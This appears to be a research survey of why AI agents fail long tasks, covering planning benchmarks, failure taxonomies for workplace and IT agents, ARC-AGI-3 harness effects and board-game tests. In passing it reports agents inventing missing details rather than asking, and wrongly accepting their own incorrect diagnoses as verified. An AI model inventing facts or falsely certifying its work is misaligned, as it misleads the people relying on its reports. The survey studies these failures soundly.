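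Tools make execution less of a limit in proportion to the share of the work they can do, and most long jobs contain some steps that a program can't take over, such as deciding whether a customer's reply settles a complaint. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps and the agent gets each right 99.9% of the time. It finishes without an error in 37% of attempts. If a program does 900 of the steps perfectly, the agent's success rate rises to 90%. But errors still compound over the steps left to the agent, so on a longer job that left it 1,000 steps, it would again succeed 37% of the time.

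Using the tool also requires the agent to decide when to use it, describe the problem correctly and notice when the result makes no sense, abilities that the swapping puzzle hardly tested. Sinha and colleagues point out that calling the right tools over a long task requires reliable execution too. An employer would therefore learn more from an agent's score with its usual tools than without them. For a developer, the score without tools still indicates how the agent will perform when no tool fits.

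*LEAD* (2026) recommends breaking a long task into smaller parts, which works without a solver. It describes accuracy falling as tasks get longer, across models of different sizes, even when the plan is trivial or supplied. It argues that scaling improves individual steps but does not solve compounding errors. Decomposition helps most if the agent can check each part before starting the next, because a mistake then ruins only one part instead of the whole job.

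### Whether models can find the plan

Experiments that supply a plan can't show whether models can find one themselves. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues long argued that they can't. His group published *Large language models still can't plan* in 2022, and in a 2024 paper proposed that language models should only suggest plans, which separate programs would check. Their tests included Blocksworld, where a robot hand restacks blocks one at a time. Models did badly even with five blocks and plans of at most 16 steps, and almost always failed when meaningless words replaced terms such as "stack". Kambhampati took this as evidence that the models recognised familiar patterns without reasoning about what each action would do.

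That conclusion no longer holds for frontier models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, compared them with classical planners, which are programs that search systematically for a sequence of actions. The researchers wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. Each task listed the available actions, the starting situation and the goal in a formal language, and another program checked every plan. The models had no tools, while each planner had up to 30 minutes per task. A 2026 revision added Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also ran the tasks with random strings in place of all the names, which makes no difference to a planner:

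| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (a widely used planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. Several of the models' valid plans ran to more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729 steps for moving people by elevator. The models produced these plans by written reasoning alone, so the horizon of 19 to 31 steps that Guo and colleagues measured can't be a general limit of transformers. Elevators may be easier to keep track of than a shuffled list, and newer models may be better at keeping track.

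Gemini's overall lead depends on Childsnack and Spanner, two domains with repetitive solutions, where it solved 89 of 90 tasks and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 156. Gemini also seemed to recognise four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, despite their random names, so it may have drawn on solutions it had seen in training. Recognition can't explain most of its success, though, because changing the names cost it only seven tasks in the four domains it never identified. The planners solved many tasks in seconds on a single processor, while the models used vastly more computing power. The planners also remain far ahead at finding the shortest plan.

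A harder test of planning is a situation where an attractive first move leads to failure. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues that agents commit too early because they judge each action by how good it looks at the moment. Considering more actions doesn't help if the agent judges them all this way. The paper proves that this policy can do arbitrarily badly in some environments, while looking even one step ahead avoids certain traps. Its method, FLARE, estimates future outcomes, uses them to revise the value of the current options, and commits to only a little at a time.

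The proof concerns policies that never look ahead, but a reasoning model can look ahead in its written reasoning. Sokoban, one of the eight competition domains, contains many such traps, because a player who pushes a box into a corner can't get it out. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, so it evidently avoided some traps, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini also trailed the planner in the elevator domain, solving 36 tasks to its 45. Mistakes there are easy to undo, so traps can't be the model's only difficulty.

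*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) shows a similar weakness in agents that use tools. Every model it tested was less accurate when predicting the next three actions than when predicting only one. Some decline is expected, since a model with 90% accuracy per action would get three in a row right 73% of the time. The models also differed in how they used earlier results. The Gemini 2.5 models did best early in a task and got worse as results accumulated, while GPT-5 did best in the middle.

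A separate planning step took more time and did not improve results in *Embo-Harness* (2026), which tested models of OpenAI's GPT-6 generation that chose each action themselves. In one version the model began to act right away, and in the other an additional call first divided the task into subtasks, which the model then carried out in order. Medium reasoning effort also did better than high effort. The models may already have planned well enough while acting, which would mean planning wasn't their limit. But a language model also wrote the plan, so a better plan might still have helped.

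### What each experiment isolates

| Experiment | What the model received | What it had to do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Running total (Sinha and colleagues) | All facts and the next step | Execution |
| Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm (Shojaee and colleagues) | Rules and a complete method | Execution, including not stopping early |
| Program for the Tower of Hanoi (Lawsen) | Rules | Recalling or devising the method |
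| Swapping neighbours by written reasoning (Guo and colleagues) | Rules | Easy planning and execution |
| Swapping neighbours with a solver (Guo and colleagues) | The solution on request | Using a tool |
| Competition tasks (Corrêa and colleagues) | Rules, start and goal | Planning and execution |

None of these experiments isolates planning, because a model that fails a competition task could have chosen a bad plan or made a mistake writing down a good one. Researchers could separate the two by letting the model choose only the sub-goals and having a reliable program carry them out. Li and colleagues did the reverse in ALFWorld by supplying the next sub-goal and leaving the model to carry it out.

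Stored knowledge is also hard to exclude, even when the prompt contains every rule. Its influence is clearest when random names replace ordinary ones. With that change, GPT-5 lost 53 of its 205 solved tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 14 of its 245.

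## What the errors of agents on workplace and software tasks show

Most jobs require workers to find some of the facts and do some of the planning themselves. To learn where agents go wrong in such work, researchers give them realistic tasks, read the traces of the failed runs and classify the mistakes. The most common type of mistake points to a bottleneck only if the agents would have succeeded had they not made it.

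### How researchers analyse errors

An error analysis usually has four steps:

1. Researchers run agents on a set of tasks and keep the traces.
2. They define categories of error, often by reading a sample of traces and grouping what they find.
3. People or language models label the failed runs. They may mark every error, only the first, or only the one that decided the result.
4. Several labellers work on the same traces separately, and the researchers measure how well they agree.

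The choice in step 3 matters because agents often recover from mistakes. An agent might mistype a command, correct it in the next step, and later fail because it misdiagnosed a bug at step 20. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake to look for as the earliest one that ultimately causes the failure, which here is the misdiagnosis. To apply this definition, a labeller has to judge what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and a trace doesn't record that.

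Labellers sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two labellers each attribute 70% of errors to control and 30% to knowledge. If they assigned these labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.70² + 0.30² = 58% of errors on average. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

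Agreement on how to label agents' failures varies a great deal. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three people familiar with agents labelled failures in multi-agent systems. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement on a measure similar to kappa was 0.72 for which agent was responsible and 0.64 for the step where the failure began. *BenchTrace* (2026) compares labels from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their kappa for the type of failure ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across six tasks, although the comparison covered only failures that both models considered central and found in roughly the same place. Human experts settled the models' disagreements.

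### Customer support in a simulated shop

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 150 customer support tasks for CoreCraft, a simulated online shop that sells computer parts. People with experience in customer support wrote the tasks, which range from counting a month's refunds to finding the cheapest fix for an order of incompatible parts. A language model marked the results against criteria written by people. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 61%, while GPT-5 scored 57%, Gemini 3 Pro 40% and Amazon's Nova 2 Pro 27%.

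The researchers sorted the failures into five levels:

| Level | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool use | Calling tools with the right inputs | Nova 1 Pro entered "gold", a loyalty tier, as a customer's ID |
| 2. Planning | Dividing a task into steps | Nova 1 Pro and Mistral Medium searched for orders by product name without first looking up the product's ID |
| 3. Adaptability | Changing an approach that fails | Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled "VortexLabs", and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards |
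| 4. Groundedness | Keeping to the facts in the context | Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from 2024, although its instructions gave the date as September 2025 |
| 5. Common sense | Inferring what nobody has stated | GPT-5 overlooked a return request |

In the last example, the agent had to find support tickets filed under "other" that belonged under "returns". One customer wanted a refund because their son had used their card without permission, which they discovered when the package arrived. GPT-5 retrieved this ticket but didn't flag it. A refund can follow either a cancellation or a return, and Ritchie and colleagues argue that the arrival of the package makes this one a return. GPT-5 very probably knew the difference, so they conclude that it had the right information but failed to connect it. But another shop might file the ticket under card fraud, so GPT-5 may instead have lacked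 knowledge of this shop's rules. One could test this by asking GPT-5 about the ticket alone, as Wu and colleagues did with the facts in their impossible tasks.

Another customer asked for the best graphics card under $900 and added, "My name under my account should be set to Sarah Kim." GPT-5 tried to change the name on the account. Ritchie and colleagues write that a person would immediately see that the customer was only identifying herself. The label "common sense" covers two explanations of this error. The error is partly a failure of communication, because the customer's sentence is so badly worded. It is also a failure of control, because GPT-5 could have looked at the account before trying to change it and didn't.

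Ritchie and colleagues report that weaker models failed mostly at levels 1 and 2 and stronger models mostly at levels 4 and 5, but they leave counting the failures at each level to future work. They have a commercial interest in the result, because they work for Surge AI, a company that sells training data, and conclude that developers need realistic environments like theirs.

Even an exact count of the first failure in each task could understate how much later abilities matter, because an agent that fails early never reaches the later difficulties. Suppose a weak model gets through the tool use in 60% of tasks and then makes the right common-sense inference in half of those. Out of 100 tasks, 40 fail at tool use, 30 fail at common sense and 30 succeed. Tool use is the most common failure, but perfect tool use would raise successes only to 50, while perfect common sense would raise them to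 60.

### Fourteen failure patterns

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy of failures that several later studies have adopted. Six experts examined traces from seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. They defined 14 failure patterns in three categories and agreed on the labels with a kappa of 0.88. Automatic labelling by a language model reached a kappa of 0.77. The full collection has more than 1,600 traces, from models released in 2025 or earlier.

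Problems of system design make up 44.2% of the labels, misalignment between agents 32.3%, and failures to verify the result 23.5%. At first sight, communication accounts for about a third. But 20.6 of the 32.3 points come from agents that drift away from the task or act against their own reasoning, which an agent can do when working alone. Sorting the 14 patterns by the ability that seems to be lacking gives a different picture:

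| Ability | Failure patterns and their share of all labels | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None | 0% |
| Communication | Not asking for clarification (6.8%), withholding information (0.8%) | 7.6% |
| Planning or control | Repeating steps (15.7%), acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), checking too little (8.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), stopping too early (6.2%) | 50.7% |
| Unclear | Not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%), checking incorrectly (9.1%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), disobeying one's role (1.5%) | 41.7% |

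Some error labels leave it unclear whether an agent's control failed. An agent that disobeys its instructions may have misunderstood them or lost track of them. One that doesn't know when to stop may not have been told when to stop, and one that accepts a wrong answer may lack the fact that would show it is wrong. Failures of control make up 51% of the errors if none of the unclear labels are counted as such, and 92% if all of them are.

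The figure for knowledge is zero only because MAST has no pattern for lacking a fact. A labeller can record only what the agent did as a result, such as approving a wrong answer.

The categories also depend on the systems that researchers study. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) presents a taxonomy for agents that belong to different owners and keep their information private. It includes some patterns that MAST lacks, such as never discovering what another agent can do. It has no counterpart for three of MAST's patterns, including the most common one, repeated steps, because they apply only to agents that share one process.

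### IT incidents

IBM and the University of California, Berkeley, applied MAST to ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations. When part of an online service fails, the agent has to identify the cause from alerts, logs and records of recent changes. The most obvious fault may be the result of another problem. For example, a database may run out of memory because a sale brought unusual traffic, so restarting the database wouldn't solve the problem.

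Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, describe the results for 310 traces from an agent running on three models. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, give further details:

| | Gemini-3-Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| True causes identified, on average | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
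| Different failure patterns per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Incorrect verification, failed runs | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| Incorrect verification, successful runs | 14% | 43% | 50% |

Incorrect verification means that the agent checked its answer and wrongly accepted it. This pattern best distinguished failed runs from successful ones, so Sebin and colleagues advise developers to require outside evidence, such as an alert that has cleared, before an agent may finish.

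Part of this association follows from the definition of incorrect verification. If an agent checks a wrong diagnosis and submits it anyway, the check was incorrect, whatever caused the wrong diagnosis. A perfect check would help by revealing the error, but the agent would still have to find the right answer. Sebin and colleagues classify incorrect verification as fatal in one passage and as recoverable in another.

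They also infer from the number of patterns per failed run that the models fail in different ways. They say Gemini's failures are isolated, while in GPT-OSS-120B a small early mismatch between reasoning and action sets off a cascade of further errors. This may be true, but a weaker model would also show more patterns if its errors were unrelated. Testing for a cascade would require correcting the early error and checking whether the later ones disappeared.

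Jha and colleagues looked further back in the runs and found many cases where the decisive evidence was available but the agent never retrieved it. Agents seldom ignored evidence they had retrieved. The paper concludes that the bottleneck is finding evidence, not reasoning about it. Such a failure could count as one of knowledge, because the agent lacked a fact, or of control, because it didn't look for it. If the agent then approved its wrong diagnosis, that would also be a verification error under MAST. Jha and colleagues also present MAST's three category shares as results for the IT traces, but the numbers are identical to those from the original collection, so they aren't evidence about IT work.

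### Failures that recur across benchmarks

A failure that appears in many unrelated studies is less likely to come from one labeller's habits or one simulated shop. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers from 2023 to 2026, covering 19 benchmarks. It merges more than sixty types of error into six groups: wrong tool calls, poor planning under several constraints, decline over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, unsafe actions, and flaws in the benchmarks themselves.

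Studies of agents repeatedly found that models good at the parts of a task could still fail the whole. On TravelPlanner, where an agent plans a trip within a budget and other limits, GPT-4 met many individual constraints but produced a fully valid plan only 0.6% of the time. A later reasoning model reached about 10%, and the best system combining a model with plan-checking programs reached about 65%. Several studies also found that agents invented missing details instead of asking for them. In one study of web agents, success fell from 40–50% on a short task to below 10% when the same task came after a long history. The information was still in the context, and the traces mostly showed agents losing track of the goal or repeating themselves, which suggests that they were limited more by control than by knowledge.

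Some of these weaknesses have shrunk. Models now choose and call single tools well. On WebArena, a test of website use, the best reported score rose from 14% to 61.7% in about eighteen months, while people score 78%. Albayaydh and colleagues find the clearest progress on short, well-specified tasks, but many of the results they review come from older models.

The review cites its overlap with independently developed taxonomies as some reassurance. However, its search covered papers on tool use, web navigation, planning, coordination over long tasks, and safety, and its groups of failures largely repeat that list. A search that included studies of factual errors might have produced a group for missing knowledge. The review also partly matches MAST's verification failures with its group for flawed benchmarks, although an agent that checks its work badly is a different problem from a benchmark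 that measures the wrong thing. The review is good evidence that these failures exist in many settings, but it doesn't show how often each one decides the result.

### Scores on professional work

Benchmarks of professional work are closer to what employers want, and models are improving on them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step professional assignments. The scores include partial credit for unfinished work. The comparison with Fable isn't exact, because GPT-6.2 Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered only 113. The leaderboard excluded the nine tasks on which a substitute model had replaced Fable.

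A five-point lead doesn't show which errors the newer model avoids, and even an absolute score can have several explanations. AA-AnalystAgent tests work with real spreadsheets and reports, and OpenAI says that Astra answered 62.5% of its questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, Astra would be right about 91% of the time on a single attempt, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62, and its errors would be occasional slips. But if it always answered the same 62.5% of questions correctly and always failed the others, it would lack something that the others require.

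A wrong answer doesn't by itself show what the model lacked. One assignment asks for California Medicaid's spending on medical transport, which the model has to calculate from the programme's expenditure reports. A wrong total could come from not knowing which services count as medical transport, overlooking a report or adding up the right figures incorrectly. The marking rule can also determine how much an error lowers the score. On Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, a single invented citation or other material factual error reduces a submission's score on the main measure to zero, however well the model planned the rest.

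### Whether the labelled mistake caused the failure

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test labels without relying on another labeller's opinion. The study uses agents repairing programs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests that check whether a repair works. Its main analysis covers 47 failed runs by an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, all on tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts.

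The researchers reconstructed the state of the work after selected steps and let the agent continue from each one many times. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates the agent's chance of success at that point. If 60% succeed from just before the agent adopts a diagnosis and 10% from just after, adopting it lowered the estimated chance by 50 percentage points. Four OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-6 Astra, then read the traces and marked the first mistake in each.

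The estimated chance of success didn't fall at 107 of the 162 steps they marked. Only seven labels were on the step with the largest fall, and 43 were on steps after the agent's chance had already dropped to almost nothing. The two models from the GPT-6 generation also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. A human labeller with a background in software engineering found mistakes in at most one of those runs, but the chance of success also didn't fall at five of the ten steps tested from that person's labels.

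The measurements are noisy. The researchers ran at least 16 continuations on each side of a labelled step, and with 16, a real fall from 55% to 45% would not show up about a third of the time. They confirmed the exact position of the largest fall with more continuations in only 13 of the 47 runs. About two thirds of the labels came from runs in which no single step accounted for half of the loss, so those runs may have had no decisive mistake to find.

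The labels also did worse in a practical test. When the researchers used the measured chances to decide when to abandon a run and start again, expected success rose from 44% to 57%. Restarting at the step a model had labelled lowered expected success by three to eight points.

However, a label can describe a real weakness even if the agent's chance of success doesn't fall at that step. The method compares each action with what the same agent would do on average from that point. If an agent always forgets to test its repair, its chance of success is low from the beginning and doesn't fall when it forgets. A fall therefore shows where an agent that can solve the task made an unusually bad choice, but it doesn't reveal an ability that the agent always lacks. Shen and colleagues also had to leave out the 28 of their 150 tasks that the agent never solved, where a missing ability would matter most.

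### Common errors and useful repairs

The most common error can be harmless. Jha and colleagues found that repeated steps were the most frequent failure pattern for all three models in the IT study. But Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and only 59% of its failed ones. Checking the same measurement again can show whether a service is recovering, so suppressing all repetition might make the agent worse.

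The gains from repairing multi-agent systems don't match the error counts either. Sebin and colleagues report that better prompts improved performance by at most about 15.6%, while changes to a system's structure improved it by up to 53%. The structural changes included fixed rules for when to stop and an agent that summarises the conversation for the others. These two changes target not knowing when to stop and lost history, which make up 12.4% and 2.8% of MAST's labels, less than the 15.7% for repeated steps. The gains aren't a reliable way to rank the error patterns, because they are the largest from particular systems and a good summary probably prevents several kinds of error.

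To repair the search for evidence in the IT tasks, Jha and colleagues first rearranged the agents' investigations to follow the path from the symptoms to the cause. Without any new data, this improved the share of tasks in which most of an agent's runs reached the right diagnosis by 14–70%, depending on the model. But choosing that order requires knowing the cause, so the order itself gave the agents information about where to look.

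Their system avoids this problem. A program that isn't given the cause selects which component to examine next and records the findings, while the model judges one component at a time. If a later finding changes the verdict on a component, the program has the model reassess that component's neighbours. On average, the system scored seven times as high as ordinary agents on consistently correct diagnoses. This suggests that managing the investigation limited those agents more than judging individual pieces of evidence did. However, the program also selects the data that the model receives for each component, so some of the improvement may come from supplying the model with better knowledge.

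## What unfamiliar games show, and how much the surrounding software matters

Failures in games with undisclosed rules are less ambiguous than workplace errors. Stored knowledge helps little, because no text in the training data explains the rules, and the player has nobody to consult or misunderstand. To win, a player has to experiment, infer the goal, plan a way to reach it and revise the plan when a guess is wrong. A failure is therefore more likely to come from planning, cognitive control or learning within the game. The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released in March 2026.

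### One game in ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, describes 135 games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. A model receives the grid as text, with a short prompt saying that it is playing a game, its goal is to win and it should reply with an action. The prompt doesn't include the rules or explain what counts as winning.

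In a game labelled s5i5, clicking one cell lengthens a coloured part, clicking another shortens a different part, and clicking a third turns the mechanism. These details come from notes that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote to itself while playing, reproduced in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A new player sees only coloured cells and has to discover which are controls, what each control does and which arrangement completes the level. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

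The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make the games unlike existing video games and unlike one another, because they suspected that models had trained heavily on the foundation's earlier puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think had used the puzzles' colour numbering in its reasoning, although it wasn't in the prompt. For official scores, the foundation therefore uses 55 "semi-private" games, which are harder than the public ones and have largely different mechanics.

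The score depends on how many actions the player needs. Thinking doesn't count, however long it takes. For each completed level, the score is

(human actions / player's actions)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed that level on their first encounter with the game. If they took 10 actions and a model took 100, the model gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with six levels the first is worth 1/21 of the total and the last 6/21. A model that completed only the first level of every such game, with three times as many actions as people, would score

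(1/3)² × 1/21 = 0.5%.

The foundation counts a game as solvable by people if at least two of the roughly ten who tried it finished it, and by that standard it states that people can solve 100% of the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players finished one public game, while six of twelve finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A model can therefore do as well as a typical person with a score far below 100%.

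### From 0.50% to 62.7%

At the release in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%, according to the paper's April revision. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.16%, a figure cited in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. The models earned all these scores on the semi-private games, using the foundation's minimal software, which it now calls the Standard harness, so the rise must come mainly from the models.

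Some of it may come from training on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could generate many lookalike games and train a model on them, which would raise its score without making it better at anything else. Making the private games different from the public ones reduces this problem, but outsiders can't tell how much of this training developers have done.

Models have also improved at other games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty in six months. At the hardest setting, they win up to 20% of runs, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. The improvement could mean that models have become better at planning in general, or that developers now train them on more games. Slay the Spire is also well known, so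 stored knowledge may help.

### The same model at 99.9%

On the day Astra launched, ARC Prize also reported that the model scored 99.9% on the same semi-private games with the Provider Adapter harness. This harness changes what the model can remember from one action to the next.

After every action, the Standard harness discards the private reasoning that the model did before replying. It keeps a record of the model's moves and its visible replies, where the model can write notes to itself. According to OpenAI, the harness also deletes the oldest messages when the history exceeds 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model can see at most 42 past grids. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning and uses *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a summary. Neither feature gives the model any information about the games.

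ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The adapter raised the model's score by 61.5 points even with effort set to "none", when the model should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain probably came from summarising the history instead of deleting it. Under the Standard harness, the model scored lower with low effort than with none. Perhaps low effort shifts some of the model's reasoning from the visible reply, which the harness keeps, to private reasoning, which is lost.

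The headline figure is the best of six scores. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft sent to journalists gave 98.6%, and that two Stanford researchers attributed such changes to rerunning tests under slightly different conditions in search of the highest score. The effort setting hardly matters on this test, since every setting with the adapter scored above 96%, but the harness matters much more. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the score from Sol's harness was 62.7%.

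With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that a frontier model that understands a game's mechanics generally acts about as efficiently as a person, though it had expected models to need far more actions than people even once they could solve the games. So when models fail at these games, it seems to be because they haven't worked out the rules, and less often because they carry out a good plan badly. The measure doesn't include cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

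### What the adapter adds

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by saying that it provides all the information a player needs and lets the model decide what to write down. Deciding what to remember is part of managing a long task, so Astra's lower score could show a weakness in control that the adapter makes up for. The foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games without this help.

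OpenAI had argued in July that the harness prevents the system from using an ability it has. Its models learn to use their earlier reasoning, which ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex preserve. The harness discards that reasoning after each move, so the model has to interpret the game again before the next one. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and added compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but the comparison with people supports its argument, because the human testers had no notepad but could still remember their thinking from one move to the next.

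Both explanations are probably partly right. Astra's notes weren't good enough to replace its lost reasoning, which is a weakness, but one that matters only when the reasoning gets lost. The two settings also can't substitute for a capable model, since Sol still scored only 38.3% with them, even on the easier public games. Keeping more of the history helps a model that can use it, as the longer context helped Claude Opus 4.8 on EdgeBench.

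### Harnesses with tools

Other harnesses give the model tools or a method of working. Before the launch, the foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. One from Duke University let the model run programs to search its own history. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on another game, bp35. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to new games, and that perceiving the grid isn't what limits frontier models.

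The second conclusion is too strong, because success on one game doesn't show that models perceive the others correctly. *DiG-bench* (2026) replaced the grids in five public games with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which officially scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level of all five. The rewritten games couldn't reproduce all the spatial logic of the originals, so they may also have been easier in other ways. Short strings also let a model keep much more of the game in its context. Gemini's low official score could therefore come from poor spatial reasoning, from losing the game's earlier history, or from both.

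Newer models do well across all the public games with fairly ordinary tools. Strands Agents, which provides software for building agents, reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with tools for searching files and running programs. When the planned moves run out, its program starts a new agent that recovers the history from a log. The model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. The company reported this score itself, and the foundation doesn't accept scores on public games as evidence of progress because developers can study those games in advance. Opus 5's official score is 30.16%, and the difference reflects both the tools and the easier public games.

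Astra wrote similar programs when ARC Prize tested it in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model run code. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it started with a pathfinding program, then added combat rules, a model of the patrols' movements and a program that compared its predictions with what happened. In *Schema* (2026), the harness itself has the agent write programs to model an unknown game. These programs are explicit world models of the kind LeCun thinks an agent needs, although a language model wrote them.

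### Closed puzzles and open-ended work

ARC Prize says it doesn't regard Astra as AGI. It cautions that the games have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, and don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player can learn a rule from a few observations, whereas a client may react differently to the same email on different days. A player also learns at once when it has completed a level, but someone who writes a strategy for a company may wait years to find out whether it was any good.

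*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people who think aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3, reports that well-designed harnesses now score close to the maximum on the public games. It recommends new tests that challenge familiar assumptions, require players to accumulate evidence, and examine how they experiment and recover from mistakes.

### A board game with the rules supplied

Epoch AI tests models on Earthborne Rangers, a longer and less tidy game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives, mostly by playing cards. Epoch AI chose it because models are unlikely to have memorised such an obscure game and because it involves little spatial reasoning. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, the test supplies the rulebook, along with a card database and a map. The agents play the first five in-game days many times and keep notes, and only the last playthroughs count towards the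 score. There are 21 objectives, and an experienced person needs two to four hours per playthrough.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far below an expert's 20 objectives and didn't improve over 30 playthroughs. Their main tactical mistake concerned fatigue, the game's version of damage. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's 24-card deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty, so the deck serves as the player's health, remaining time and supply of cards.

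| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

These figures fit the formula

rounds = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round),

as if ordinary play used up one more card each round. By this formula, a threat that causes one extra point of fatigue per round shortens an expert's day from 15 rounds to about nine.

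Creatures and obstacles keep causing fatigue until the player deals with them. An expert first neutralises them with few cards, which leaves plenty for the objectives. The agents often went straight for the objectives, took the fatigue and left useful resources unused. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* describes a similar weakness, where an agent chooses the action that looks best at the moment and does worse later as a result.

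To test whether the agents didn't know the right tactics, Epoch AI gave them a guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. The agents achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives with it, so missing knowledge of tactics explained only part of the gap. Epoch AI later wrote a second guide with specific steps to follow, which helped more. This fits the view that planning was the limit, because the second guide supplied more of the plan, but that guide also contained more information.

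The agents also explored too little. Players build their own decks, and Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. A sensible player would try many decks in the unscored playthroughs, but Opus 4.8 tried only a fifth to a quarter as many as the older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1.

### What newer models changed

This picture was out of date two months later. The November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have performed above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best human. The benchmark's makers recruited the 13 human players through their own networks, and some had experience with the game. The best player achieved all 21 objectives.

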